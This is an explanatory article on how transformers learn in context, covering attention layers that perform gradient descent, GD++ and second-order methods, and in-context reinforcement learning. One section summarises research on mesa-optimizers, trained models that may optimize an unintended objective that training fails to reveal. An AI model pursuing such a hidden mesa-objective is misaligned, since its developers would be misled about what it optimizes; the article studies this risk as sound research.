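# Transformers that implement gradient descent and reinforcement learning in context

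## What does it mean for a trained network to learn within its context?

In-context learning is when a model gets better at a task by using data in its input, with no change to its weights. The best-known examples come from transformers, the neural networks behind current large language models. When a prompt includes a few solved examples, the model does better on the next case than it would without them. Since 2022 researchers have also trained small transformers to do this with simple numerical problems, where it is easier to inspect the network and see how it improves. Some of these models improve by running gradient descent, a standard learning algorithm, on the data in their input. Other transformers improve their behaviour in simulated environments by trial and error, also with their weights frozen.

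These models interest AI safety researchers because they appear to have acquired a learning algorithm through ordinary training, without a programmer writing it. Judging that claim requires some background, starting with how a network computes.

### Weights, training and the forward pass

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It computes an output by multiplying and adding the numbers in its input according to the weights, and applying simple nonlinear functions along the way. A forward pass is one such run from input to output, with the weights fixed.

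The weights start out random, so the output is useless at first. A training procedure runs the network on an example and computes the loss, a number that is larger the further the output is from the desired one. It then works backwards through the network to find how each weight affected the loss (the backward pass) and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. After enough rounds of this, the developers freeze the weights, and from then on using the network only involves running forward passes.

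On this picture, all the learning happens during training. Getting the finished model to do something new requires fine-tuning, which means resuming training on examples of the new task. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) puts the usual requirement at thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples. In-context learning needs far fewer, often a few dozen, and doesn't change the weights. Whatever the model learns from the examples must be stored in the temporary numbers it computes during the forward pass.

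### Attention

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for translation. Its input is a sequence of tokens. In a language model, a token is a word or a piece of one, and in the experiments on numerical problems, it is a list of numbers. The network first turns each token into a vector (512 numbers long in the original base model) and adds information about the token's place in the sequence. Each position then has its own vector, which a stack of layers updates one layer at a time.

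Each layer adds its result to the running vector instead of replacing it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, calls this vector the "residual stream" and describes each layer as contributing a small update to it. An algorithm that refines an estimate step by step needs somewhere to store it between steps, and the residual stream is an obvious candidate.

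Attention is the part of a layer that moves information between positions. The layer multiplies each position's vector by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at one position with the keys at the others by taking dot products (multiply matching entries, add up the results), and a function called the softmax converts these scores into positive numbers that sum to one. The output is the sum of the values, weighted by those numbers:

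Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here Q, K and V stack the queries, keys and values of all positions, and d is the length of a key. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing too large. If a query scores 2, 0 and 0 against three keys, the softmax gives weights of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, so the output is mostly the first position's value. Zhao compares the query to a request, the key to an address and the value to the content stored there.

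A layer usually runs several of these operations, called "heads", in parallel, each with its own matrices. Language models also apply a causal mask, which blocks each position from reading later ones, since a model in training could otherwise read the token it has to predict. After attention, a small feed-forward network transforms each position's vector separately. This network carries no information between positions, so examples earlier in the input can influence the answer at the end only through attention.

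The word "weight" has two senses here. The matrices that produce queries, keys and values are weights in the ordinary sense, and they stay frozen after training. The network computes the attention weights afresh for every input, so it can treat the same final question differently depending on what precedes it. Much of the theory uses linear self-attention, a simplified version that drops the softmax and weights the values by the key-query products.

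### Learning or recognising?

Brown and colleagues used the term "in-context learning" in their paper on GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights. They described training as an outer loop, which changes the weights over a huge body of text. The inner loop takes place within a forward pass, as the model adapts to the task in its input text. They tested the inner loop by giving GPT-3 a task purely as text, typically with 10 to 100 demonstrations. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the model scored 64.3% with no demonstrations, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with as many as they allowed. Across their benchmarks, larger models generally gained more from demonstrations than smaller ones.

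It is unclear whether this counts as learning. Suppose the prompt lists *maison* → *house* and *chat* → *cat*, then *chien*, and the model answers *dog*. It may have learned nothing about French from the two examples. Its training text contained plenty of French, so the examples may only have indicated which of its existing abilities to use. In a footnote, Brown and colleagues left open whether the model learns new tasks from scratch or recognises patterns from its training. This is hard to settle with a language model because nobody knows exactly what its weights already contain.

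Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, got around this by inventing a task whose answer could not be in the weights. The task is in-context regression. For every training sequence they drew a new random linear function f(x) = w·x, where the input x and the hidden coefficients w are each lists of 20 random numbers. The sequence shows the model pairs of inputs and outputs from that function, followed by one new input, the query:

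x₁, f(x₁), x₂, f(x₂), …, xₖ, f(xₖ), x_query

The model has to output f(x_query), and the loss is the squared difference between its answer and the true one. The next sequence uses a different function, so remembering the last one doesn't help. The model can still reuse a method for getting from examples to a prediction.

They trained a transformer with 12 layers and 9.5 million weights on this task from scratch, using no text, for 500,000 steps of 64 sequences each. They scaled the error so that a model that always answers zero has an error of 1. Twenty examples are just enough to determine twenty unknown coefficients, and least squares, the optimal method here, reaches zero error with that many. The transformer's error was 0.02 with 20 examples and 0.0006 with 40.

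The model must be working out its answers from the examples, because memorisation does not explain these numbers. The model met about 32 million functions in training. If it had stored them all and answered with the best match, its error would still have been around 0.2. In another run, Garg and colleagues used only 10,000 distinct functions. The best match among those would give an error of about 0.5, but the model's accuracy hardly changed.

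The same approach also worked for nonlinear functions. On random decision trees, with 100 examples in the context, a transformer reached an error of 0.12. XGBoost, a widely used tree-learning program, had an error of 0.62, which fell to 0.31 when the researchers gave it only the signs of the inputs, the only information these trees use.

So some transformers do learn from their context, at least in this narrow setting. Low error alone does not show which method they use, because several different procedures would produce nearly the same predictions on these sequences.

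### Gradient descent on a squared error

Least squares finds the coefficients in one calculation. Gradient descent gets there by repeated small corrections. It starts from a guess at w, checks how wrong the guess is on the N example pairs, and moves w in the direction that reduces the average squared error fastest:

w ← w − (η/N) Σᵢ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ

The term in brackets is the error on example i, where yᵢ is the true output. Multiplying it by the input xᵢ shows which coefficients contributed to the error, and in which direction. The learning rate η sets the size of the step.

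Suppose the model has a single coefficient w, the context holds the pairs (1, 3) and (2, 6), and the step size η is 0.2. Starting from w = 0, the errors are −3 and −6. Multiplied by their inputs, they become −3 and −12, which average −7.5, so the first step raises w to 1.5. The second step raises it to 2.25, and every further step halves the remaining distance to 3, the correct answer, which least squares gives at once. A procedure that stops after a step or two therefore leaves an error that least squares would not, and experimenters can look for that error.

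Gradient descent has two roles here that are easy to confuse. Developers use a version of it to train the transformer, which changes the network's weights. The claim about in-context learning is that the trained transformer also does something equivalent on the pairs in its input, improving a temporary estimate while its weights stay fixed. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2023) gives attention weights that carry out exactly one such step, then checks whether training finds them.

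### Learning from rewards

In regression the context includes the correct answer for every example, but in reinforcement learning no correct answers are given. An agent is in some state, such as a position in a maze, and chooses an action. The environment then returns a new state and a number called the reward. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, which may be random, assigning a probability to each action in each state. In many tasks the agent acts until it reaches an end state and then starts again, and each such run is called an episode.

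The aim is a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time. Designers often discount later rewards, so quick success counts for more. *Reinforcement Learning*, a 2024 overview of the field, gives the example of a discount factor of 0.99, which makes a reward of 1 after 15 steps worth 0.86.

The simplest reinforcement learning problem is the multi-armed bandit, which has a fixed set of actions with unknown average rewards and no changing state. Unlike in regression, the agent only finds out about the actions it tries, so it has to try some that may turn out badly. If it settles too early on a decent action, it may never discover the best one.

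Conventional reinforcement learning improves the policy by changing the network's weights. In in-context reinforcement learning, the weights stay fixed and the policy also takes as input a record of what has happened so far in the task, often over many episodes. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) identifies such systems by whether they improve as the context grows, and reports the common hypothesis that the forward pass carries out a reinforcement learning algorithm on the record. One way to build such a system is algorithm distillation, which trains a transformer on the histories of other agents as they learn (*In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, 2022). The doubt about GPT-3 also applies here, since an agent could improve by working out which familiar task it faces.

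### Optimizers that training might build

Before these experiments, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) raised the underlying safety question in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They asked what happens when a trained model is itself an optimizer. They define a system as an optimizer if it is "internally searching through a search space" of possible outputs, policies, plans, strategies or the like for those that "score high according to some objective function that is explicitly represented within the system".

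Whether a system meets the definition depends on how it works inside, not on the results it produces. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in the bottle very well, but it does not meet the definition because its designer, not the cap, searched for a way to do so.

Training is an optimizer under this definition, since it searches through possible weights for ones with a low loss. Hubinger and colleagues call it the base optimizer. If the network it finds also runs an optimization process, that network is a mesa-optimizer (*mesa* is Greek for "below", as *meta* is for "above"). They use the term for the whole network and the algorithm it runs, and warn against picturing a little agent inside. Each optimizer has its own objective. Programmers directly choose only the base objective. The mesa-objective is whatever objective the base optimizer found that gave good results in training.

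In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues described two dangers of mesa-optimizers, trained models that are themselves optimizers. A system might optimize powerfully without its developers intending it. It might also optimize for the wrong thing, and training might not reveal the mistake. Suppose every door in an agent's training mazes is red, and the agent is rewarded for reaching doors. An agent that learns to seek red objects will look perfect until it enters a maze with blue doors. Hubinger and colleagues saw no dangerous mesa-optimizers in the systems that existed then, and they described the conditions that produce mesa-optimizers as very poorly understood.

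The transformers trained on regression may be small, harmless examples of mesa-optimizers. The base optimizer is the training procedure, and its objective is low prediction error averaged over millions of functions. If the trained network performs gradient descent, it also has an inner objective, the squared error on the few pairs in its current input, and it searches over coefficients for that one function. von Oswald and colleagues wrote that trained transformers "become mesa-optimizers" in this way. The researchers chose tasks that reward learning from examples, so it is no accident that something in the network learns. But they didn't specify the method, and it need not resemble the one that trained the network. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024), a review of compositionality in neural networks, points out that the inner algorithm can differ from the training procedure in its learning rate,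 update rule and built-in biases.

It is disputed whether a few fixed steps of gradient descent count as "search", and whether a squared error that nobody can point to in the network is "explicitly represented". Under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, good predictions can't settle whether a network is an optimizer, because something can perform well without optimizing, as a bottle cap does when it holds water in a bottle. Answering the question requires examining the weights and what the layers compute with them.

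## How can attention layers perform gradient descent?

Transformers have no built-in routine for gradient descent, but their attention layers can perform it by comparing vectors and adding up weighted values. Von Oswald and colleagues showed that a single linear self-attention layer can compute a full gradient step. They chose the weights by hand, so their result shows what a transformer could compute. Experiments are needed to determine whether training ever finds such weights.

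### Moving the targets instead of the coefficients

Take N example pairs and a linear model that predicts Wx for the input x. Its loss is

L(W) = (1/2N) Σᵢ |W xᵢ − yᵢ|²

W holds the coefficients (a single row of numbers if y is one number), and the ½ only cancels a 2 that appears when differentiating. In this notation, the gradient step with learning rate η is

ΔW = −(η/N) Σᵢ (W xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢᵀ

The difficulty is where to keep W. A frozen network can't store the new value in its weights. But look at the error on example i after the step:

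(W + ΔW) xᵢ − yᵢ = W xᵢ − (yᵢ − ΔW xᵢ)

The right-hand side has the old coefficients and a new target. So subtracting ΔW xᵢ from every target while leaving W unchanged gives the same errors, and therefore the same loss, as updating W. The targets are part of the input, which each layer can rewrite.

Suppose the pairs are (1, 2) and (2, 4), so the true coefficient is 2, and W starts at 0. The errors, prediction minus target, are −2 and −4. Multiplied by their inputs they become −2 and −8, which average −5, so a gradient step of size 0.2 gives ΔW = 1. With W at 1, the model predicts 1 and 2, leaving errors of −1 and −2. Keeping W at 0 and subtracting those predictions from the targets gives the same errors, because the new targets, 1 and 2, are the parts of the original targets that the updated model doesn't yet explain.

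The query has no known target, so its y-slot starts at 0. The same subtraction as for the others gives 0 − 1 × 3 = −3. Flipping the sign at the end gives 3, the prediction of a model with W = 1.

### One layer, one step

Now let each token hold an input and its target together, as (x, y). The layer has to add −ΔW xⱼ to the y-slot of token j. Written out, with W₀ for the starting coefficients, that amount is

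−ΔW xⱼ = (η/N) Σᵢ (W₀ xᵢ − yᵢ)(xᵢ · xⱼ)

This already has the form of linear self-attention, a sum of values weighted by key-query products. After the sum, a further learned matrix, the projection, multiplies the result before the layer adds it to the running vector. The parts match up as follows:

| Part of the layer | What it contains | Role in the gradient step |
|---|---|---|
| Query of token j | xⱼ | the input whose prediction should change |
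| Key of token i | xᵢ | the input of example i |
| Value of token i | (0, W₀ xᵢ − yᵢ) | the starting model's error on example i |
| Projection | multiplication by η/N | learning rate and averaging |

The matrices that do this are simple. The query and key matrices copy x and erase y. With W₀ = 0, the value matrix erases x and flips the sign of y.

In the example, multiplying the query token's 3 by the keys 1 and 2 gives scores of 3 and 6. The values are −2 and −4, so the weighted sum is 3 × (−2) + 6 × (−4) = −30, and multiplying by η/N = 0.1 gives −3. Flipping the sign gives a prediction of 3, as before. The layer applies the same operation to the two example tokens at the same time, which reduces their targets to 1 and 2.

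That leaves everything in place for another step, so a second layer with the same weights can take it, and then a third:

| Layers applied | Remaining targets | Query's y-slot | Equivalent W | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2, 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1, 2 | −3 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.5, 1 | −4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 0.25, 0.5 | −5.25 | 1.75 | 5.25 |

The true answer is 6, and each layer halves the distance to it. A network with K layers takes exactly K steps, even if it is still far from the answer. The column for W is included only to help the reader, and no token ever contains 1.5 or 1.75.

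Unlike in ordinary attention, the query token can read from the examples but no token, including itself, can read from it, because its y-slot holds a running prediction rather than a real target. If W₀ = 0, this restriction makes no difference in the first layer because the slot is empty. In the second layer the slot holds −3, and if the query token also read from itself, the prediction would fall to 1.8 instead of rising to 4.5.

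The weights are also not unique. The layer's output depends only on the product of the key and query matrices and the product of the projection and value matrices. Doubling one product and halving the other leaves the output unchanged, so anyone comparing a trained layer with the construction has to correct for scale first.

Leaving out the softmax is a larger departure. A softmax would turn the scores 3 and 6 into weights of about 0.05 and 0.95, which are not proportional to the dot products, and it can't produce negative weights. Von Oswald and colleagues give an approximate remedy. For small scores s, the exponential inside the softmax is close to 1 + s, so each weight is roughly a constant plus a part proportional to the dot product. A second attention head can subtract the constant.

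With W₀ = 0, one such layer predicts (η/N) Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ · x_query), a sum of the known targets that gives more weight to examples similar to the query. Statisticians have used this kind of estimate, called kernel smoothing, since the 1960s. Von Oswald and colleagues accept that kernel smoothing and gradient descent are equivalent descriptions of a single layer, but they argue that the smoothing view doesn't carry over to deeper networks. The table above supports their argument, since the second layer works on the error left by the first, as an iterative optimizer would.

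The link between attention and gradient descent is fairly old. *Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens* (2023) calls a linear layer trained by gradient descent the "dual form" of linear attention and cites work going back to 1964. It also argues that constructions of this type are limited as explanations because they assume a linear regression task, matrices of a particular form, and tokens that already combine x and y.

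### Preconditioning and GD++

The example has a single coefficient. With several, plain gradient descent can be slow because it uses the same step size η in every direction, while the curvature of the loss (how fast its slope changes) can differ between directions. Each step multiplies the error in a direction by 1 − η × curvature. If the curvatures are 4 and 1, any η above 0.5 makes the error grow in the direction with curvature 4. The best compromise is η = 0.4, which still leaves 60% of the error in both directions after each step.

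Preconditioning means multiplying the gradient by a matrix A before taking the step, to even out such differences. Here, a matrix that divides the gradient by 4 in the steep direction and leaves it unchanged in the flat one would reach the solution in one step. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023) proved in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* that linear self-attention can do this too. Each layer compares xᵢ with A xⱼ instead of xⱼ, so L layers perform L preconditioned steps, each with its own A. But A is part of the frozen weights, so it can only suit inputs typical of the task, while the ideal matrix depends on the examples in the prompt.

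GD++ gets around this by computing its correction from the prompt. Besides the usual change to the targets, each layer also transforms every input:

x ← (I − γXXᵀ) x

Here I is the identity matrix, X has the example inputs as its columns, and γ is a small constant. The eigenvalues of XXᵀ are the curvatures of the loss, apart from the factor 1/N. A single attention head can make both changes at once because they use the same dot products. The value of token i becomes (xᵢ, W₀ xᵢ − yᵢ), and the projection multiplies the x part by −γ and the y part by η/N.

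The transformation turns a curvature of λ into λ(1 − γλ)². With γ = 0.1, a curvature of 4 becomes 4 × 0.6² = 1.44, and a curvature of 1 becomes 0.9² = 0.81, so their ratio falls from 4 to about 1.8. With the best step size, each step now leaves 28% of the error instead of 60%. Another layer with the same γ lowers the ratio to about 1.5.

However, a large γ can erase information. For example, γ = 0.1 multiplies a direction with curvature 10 by zero, so the model loses whatever the inputs contained along it. In von Oswald and colleagues' tasks with 25 examples of 10 numbers each, the curvatures across 10,000 tasks lay between about 0.1 and 7.7, so γ = 0.1 would be safe and would cut the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest from about 80 to about 16.

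Vladymyrov, Sandler and colleagues (2024) proved in *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* that, with suitable constants, GD++ gets within an error ε of the least-squares prediction in a number of layers that grows like log κ + log log(1/ε), where κ is the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. Plain gradient descent needs on the order of κ log(1/ε) steps. The double logarithm means that, once the method is close, each layer roughly doubles the number of correct digits, which is typical of Newton's method, an algorithm that uses curvature directly. "Gradient descent" is therefore a slightly misleading name for what a deep stack of these layers could do.

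### Nonlinear functions

Everything so far fits straight lines, or their equivalents in more dimensions, and adding more linear attention layers does not change that. Vladymyrov and colleagues proved that with any number of these layers, the output for the query is a linear function of the query's x, although the function's coefficients can depend on the examples in very complicated ways. Consequently, if the inputs follow a normal distribution and the target function is nonlinear, no stack of linear attention layers has a lower expected error than the best linear predictor, as Sun, Jadbabaie and Azizan (2025) showed in *On the Role of Transformer Feed-Forward Layers in Nonlinear In-Context Learning*.

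An ordinary transformer also has feed-forward networks (often called MLPs, for multilayer perceptrons), and these fill the gap. Suppose such a network replaces each x with a list of features m(x) and leaves y alone. The attention layer that follows then performs its usual step, now on the loss

(1/2N) Σᵢ |W m(xᵢ) − yᵢ|²

The model is still linear in the features, but it can be a curve in x. For example, the pairs (1, 1) and (2, 4) come from y = x². If the feed-forward network squares x, the tokens become (1, 1) and (4, 4), and a query of 3 becomes 9. With a step size of 0.1, one attention layer gives 0.05 × (1 × 9 + 4 × 36) = 7.65. The next gives about 8.8, moving toward the correct answer of 9.

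But the features have to be the right ones, and the network needs room for them. Sun and colleagues analyzed this for quadratic functions, using a feed-forward layer that multiplies pairs of numbers. This layer is a simplified version of a type common in current language models. For inputs of 20 numbers, there are 231 features: a constant, the 20 numbers, and their 210 squares and pairwise products. A single block of feed-forward and attention layers needs space for all of them in each token. A deeper network needs less space because it can work on different groups of features in different blocks.

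The feed-forward weights limit this extension because they are frozen. The features are therefore the same for every prompt, and the gradient steps only change how the model combines them.

### When x and y arrive separately

The construction assumes that every token contains both an input and its target. In Garg and colleagues' experiments, inputs and targets were separate tokens, and ordinary text isn't organized into such pairs either. The dot products in the gradient step can't link xᵢ to yᵢ unless an earlier step combines them in one token.

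An earlier attention layer can join each x with its y by copying. Suppose each token includes a code for its position, and the codes for different positions have a dot product of zero. The layer's key matrix picks out a token's own code, and its query matrix picks out the code and shifts it by one, so the query of the token at position 5 matches only the key at position 6. If position 5 holds an x, the layer copies the y from position 6 into the space where position 5's code was, which makes a joined token (x, y). A second head can blank out the leftover y tokens so that they don't count as extra examples.

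von Oswald and colleagues proved that both linear and softmax attention can copy in this way. It costs a layer: a network with two attention layers that receives separate tokens spends one on copying and has one left for gradient descent. In a language model, the causal mask would also block an x from reading the y that comes after it, but the same trick works in reverse, with each y position copying the x before it. Versions of the construction for such sequences come up again with models trained to predict the next token.

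### A longer construction from standard parts

At about the same time, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) used a different method to reach a similar conclusion in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*. They kept the standard transformer, with its softmax and feed-forward networks, and showed that one layer can copy numbers from an earlier position, multiply, divide, or take weighted sums. They then wrote gradient descent as a program made of these operations.

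One step of gradient descent on one example takes nine operations, each with its own layer. The program copies x to the position of its y, computes the prediction w·x, subtracts y to get the error, and multiplies the error by x. It then writes the current coefficients w into the token, adds a term that shrinks them slightly (a common safeguard against overfitting), and computes the new coefficients. Finally, it copies the new coefficients to the position of the next input and multiplies them by that input to get a prediction.

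Multiplication takes some ingenuity here, since the feed-forward network has no operation for it. Akyürek and colleagues used the curved shape of GeLU, the nonlinear function inside many transformers. For small numbers a and b,

ab ≈ √(π/2) × [GeLU(a + b) − GeLU(a) − GeLU(b)]

With a = b = 0.1, the right-hand side is about 0.0099, while the true product is 0.01. Linear self-attention doesn't need this approximation because it already multiplies a query, a key and a value. A gradient step changes a prediction by a sum of products that also have three factors: an error, the input that goes with it, and the query. This is why von Oswald and colleagues' construction needs one layer, while Akyürek and colleagues' needs nine.

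One linear attention layer takes a step on all the examples together, while the longer program handles them one at a time, so it needs more layers as the number of examples grows and would need hundreds for 40 examples. The deepest transformers in Akyürek and colleagues' experiments had 16 layers and received 40 examples, so they can't have been running this program over the whole context.

On the other hand, the longer program stores the coefficients. After each step, the token contains w as a list of numbers that can be read directly, whereas the shorter construction only implies w through how far the targets have moved. This difference could matter for Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer, which depends on what a network represents explicitly. Linear attention can also store w. *An extension of linear self-attention for in-context learning* (Hagiwara, 2025) describes a version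 that places w in the input and updates it at every layer with three attention heads. The input is rather artificial, however, because it must include an identity matrix and data already scaled by the square root of the learning rate.

Earlier theory had already shown that transformers can in principle compute almost anything, but Akyürek and colleagues point out that those proofs generally assume very high precision, very deep networks or an external memory. The gradient descent construction is more informative because it fits a step into one layer whose matrices are nearly all zeros and ones, and training could at least plausibly find a solution that small.

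The construction shows only that transformers could plausibly perform gradient descent. Akyürek and colleagues say that their proofs bound the size of network needed to implement an algorithm, "though not necessarily learn" it. They also built a second program from the same four operations, which solves the regression problem without gradient descent. It keeps a running inverse of the matrix that least squares has to invert, and updates it with each example. It stores on the order of d² numbers per token for inputs of length d, while the gradient program stores on the order of d. Both programs run on the same architecture, so a transformer could in principle use either.

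## Do trained transformers arrive at gradient descent on regression tasks?

Trained transformers do arrive at gradient descent in the simplest case. When von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear self-attention layer on regression problems, its weights matched, up to a scale factor, the ones they had worked out by hand to implement gradient descent. Networks with more layers do better than plain gradient descent, and researchers disagree about how to describe the method these networks use.

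### Comparing a trained layer with the construction

The experiments, first released in 2022, were deliberately small. Each task had 10 hidden coefficients and 10 noiseless examples, which were just enough to determine the coefficients. Each input was a list of 10 numbers between −1 and 1. The layer had to predict y for an eleventh input, and only that prediction counted towards the loss. Every training step used 2,048 new tasks.

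The researchers compared the trained layer with the hand-built one, which performs one gradient step starting from zero coefficients. The hand-built layer's only adjustable number is the learning rate, and they searched for the value that gave the lowest error over 10,000 tasks. They then ran both layers on 10,000 validation tasks.

The comparison is more informative because one gradient step solves these problems poorly. With the best learning rate, it still leaves about half the error of a model that always predicts zero, while least squares would leave none. The trained layer had the same loss as the gradient step.

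Still, two methods can have the same average error and make different mistakes, so the researchers also compared the layers' individual predictions and their sensitivities, meaning how much the prediction changes when each number in the query changes. A linear layer predicts w·x for some w that depends on the examples, so its sensitivities are w, the coefficients it has in effect learned from the prompt. Cosine similarity measures how closely two such lists point in the same direction. It is 1 for (1, 2) and (2, 4), and 0.8 for (1, 2) and (2, 1). Because it ignores magnitude, the researchers also measured the distance between the lists. Agreement was almost perfect on both measures, so the two layers infer nearly the same function from the same ten examples.

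This evidence concerns only the outputs. To compare the weights, the researchers corrected for scale and averaged the trained matrices with the hand-built ones. The averaged network had the same loss as the two originals. There would be no reason to expect this if the two networks reached the same answers by different means. Once rescaled, the trained matrices also have the same pattern of ones and zeros as the hand-built matrices.

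In a last test, they applied the trained layer repeatedly to its own output, although they had trained it for a single pass. The error soon diverged, as it did with the hand-built layer, because a learning rate chosen to reduce the error most in one step is too large to repeat. When they scaled both updates down to 75%, both errors fell steadily over 50 repetitions. If the weights match, the two layers must behave alike, so this test mostly serves as a check on the averaging test. Of all these tests, the comparison of weights bears most directly on the algorithm.

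### More layers, and softmax

The match becomes looser as the network gets closer to an ordinary transformer:

| Network | Closest match | Quality of the match |
|---|---|---|
| One linear layer | One step of gradient descent | Nearly exact, in outputs and weights |
| One linear layer applied two or ten times | GD++ with one learning rate and one γ | Nearly exact, in outputs and weights |
| Five linear layers with separate weights | GD++ with its own learning rate and γ in each layer | Nearly exact in outputs, but averaging the weights usually fails |
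| One softmax layer with one head | One step of gradient descent | Poor |
| One softmax layer with two heads | One step of gradient descent | Good, but with a higher error than the gradient step |

The result in the second row surprised the researchers. They trained a network that passes its input through the same layer twice, and it beat two steps of plain gradient descent. Its inferred coefficients resembled those of plain gradient descent early in training, but later aligned with those of GD++, the variant that also transforms the inputs at each step.

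With five separate layers, the loss came close to zero and the outputs again matched GD++, but averaging the weights raised the loss for most random starting points. The researchers suspect that their correction for scale is too simple here, since a change of scale in one layer can cancel a change in another. They may be right, but the evidence that the five-layer network implements GD++ still comes only from its outputs.

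The trained two-head softmax layer also learned to use its second head to subtract the unwanted constant. The unwanted entries of the two heads' matrices had opposite signs and nearly cancelled out. Layer normalization, a standard component that rescales each token's vector, also raised the error and weakened the match with gradient descent.

Two further experiments tested other parts of the theory. When inputs and targets arrived as separate tokens, a trained two-layer network matched one gradient step instead of two. The construction predicts this because it needs the first layer to copy each input and its target into one token. For nonlinear functions, the researchers used sine waves of varying height and phase, and put a feed-forward network before the attention layer. They trained one version with free attention weights and another with those weights fixed to perform a gradient step.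 The two produced very similar curves, both before and after the attention layer. However, the sensitivities only describe a curved function's slope at one point, so this comparison is weaker than the linear one.

### Why a single layer ends at a gradient step

Three papers from 2023 proved the one-layer result. Ahn and colleagues showed that a single linear layer reaches its lowest possible expected loss by taking one gradient step. If the inputs follow a standard normal distribution, the best learning rate is n/(n + d + 1) for n examples of d numbers each. That is about 0.48 for 10 examples of 10 numbers, and about 0.99 for 1,000 examples. A smaller step works better with few examples because the gradient is less reliable.

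A plain step is no longer best when some inputs vary more than others. As Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023) explain in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, one plain step from zero with many examples produces coefficients close to Λw instead of w, where Λ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. If one input has variance 4 and another has variance 1, the first coefficient comes out four times too large relative to the second. The best layer corrects for this with a preconditioned step. By Ahn and colleagues' formula, with 20 examples it multiplies the gradient by about 0.22 in the first direction and 0.77 in the second, and with more examples these factors approach 0.25 and 1.

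The third paper, *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma, 2023), explains why training leads to gradient descent in particular. It studies regression with noisy targets, where the best possible predictor is ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients. The paper shows that the layer's loss equals a constant plus the average squared distance between the coefficients the layer infers and the ones ridge regression would infer, so training pushes the layer towards ridge regression. But ridge regression requires inverting a matrix that depends on the examples, and a single linear layer can only add up products of the numbers in its tokens, so the closest it can get is a gradient step.

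Mahankali and colleagues also replaced the linear targets with nonlinear ones, such as the outputs of random neural networks of any depth. Under some symmetry conditions, the best layer still performs one gradient step on a linear model, even though no linear model fits the data. This is a good reason not to read too much into the one-layer result, since the layer performs a gradient step because it can't do anything better.

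The loss is non-convex, so training could in principle get stuck before it reaches the best weights. Zhang and colleagues proved that, for one linear layer, gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) always reaches weights with the lowest possible loss from a suitable random start. Theory and experiment therefore agree on what a single linear layer learns to compute and why.

Theorems about deeper networks are weaker. Ahn and colleagues fixed many of the weights at zero and found critical points, where the loss surface is flat and training could stop, some of which correspond to several steps of preconditioned gradient descent. If the layers may also transform the inputs, and the inputs vary equally in all directions, the algorithm at the critical point is GD++. They also proved that the loss can have several critical points, so these results don't establish where training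 must end. But when they trained three-layer networks under the same restrictions, on inputs of five numbers, the loss fell almost to zero and the matrices took the predicted form.

### Did the researchers fit GD++ to the network?

An obvious objection to the results for deeper networks is that, with enough parameters to tune, one can make almost any algorithm resemble almost any network. Von Oswald and colleagues introduced GD++ after plain gradient descent had failed to match, and GD++ adds parameters to tune, ten of them for the five-layer network.

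They trained the learning rates and γ values to predict well on the regression tasks, just as they trained the transformer. They did not fit these values to the transformer's predictions, so the tuning did not guarantee that the two would agree. They also tuned few parameters, only two for the looped network and ten for the five-layer network, where the ten take the place of roughly 2,400 weights.

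The trained weights of the looped network provide another check, because γ can be read directly from them. It was 0.179 for tasks with 10 examples, 0.099 with 25, 0.056 with 50 and 0.029 with 100. More examples mean larger curvatures, which require a smaller γ. All four values are small enough not to erase information about the inputs, and they are close to the values separately calculated to even out the curvatures.

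Ahn and colleagues' critical points also support the gradient descent interpretation, because they come from the training loss rather than from a search for an algorithm that fits. Their analysis also explains why GD++ doesn't appear in single-layer models. Transforming the inputs only helps later layers, so it has no effect on the loss when done in the last or only layer.

So the overfitting objection mostly fails, but a related one is harder to dismiss for deep networks. When a deep network's error is close to zero, its predictions are close to those of any other accurate method, whatever algorithm each uses. Its final output is therefore weak evidence of which algorithm it uses, and the useful evidence is how its answer improves from layer to layer.

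### The case for a second-order method

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) looked at those intermediate layers in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*. They used a standard 12-layer transformer with softmax attention, trained in the same way as Garg and colleagues' model. They froze the network and trained a separate linear readout to turn each layer's vector into a prediction, which gave them 12 successive predictions for every query.

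They compared these with the successive predictions of known algorithms. Gradient descent is a first-order method, meaning that it uses only the slope of the loss. Second-order methods also use its curvature. The example Fu and colleagues chose, Iterative Newton, builds up an estimate M of the inverse of the matrix S that least squares has to invert:

M ← 2M − M S M

Suppose S is the number 4, so its inverse is 0.25, and the first guess is 0.1. The next guesses are 0.16, about 0.22 and about 0.246. The relative error goes from 0.6 to 0.36, 0.13 and 0.017, because each iteration squares it. Gradient descent with the same starting factor would multiply the error by 0.6 at every step and need eight steps to reach 0.017. Three Newton iterations thus reach the same error as eight gradient steps here, and ten reach the same error as about a thousand.

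For each layer of the transformer, Fu and colleagues found how many steps of Newton's method and of gradient descent gave errors most like the transformer's. From layer 3 to layer 9, each layer matched about three more Newton iterations than the one before. The matching number of gradient steps grew exponentially, and some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of gradient steps. By the last few layers, the transformer had essentially reached the least-squares answer.

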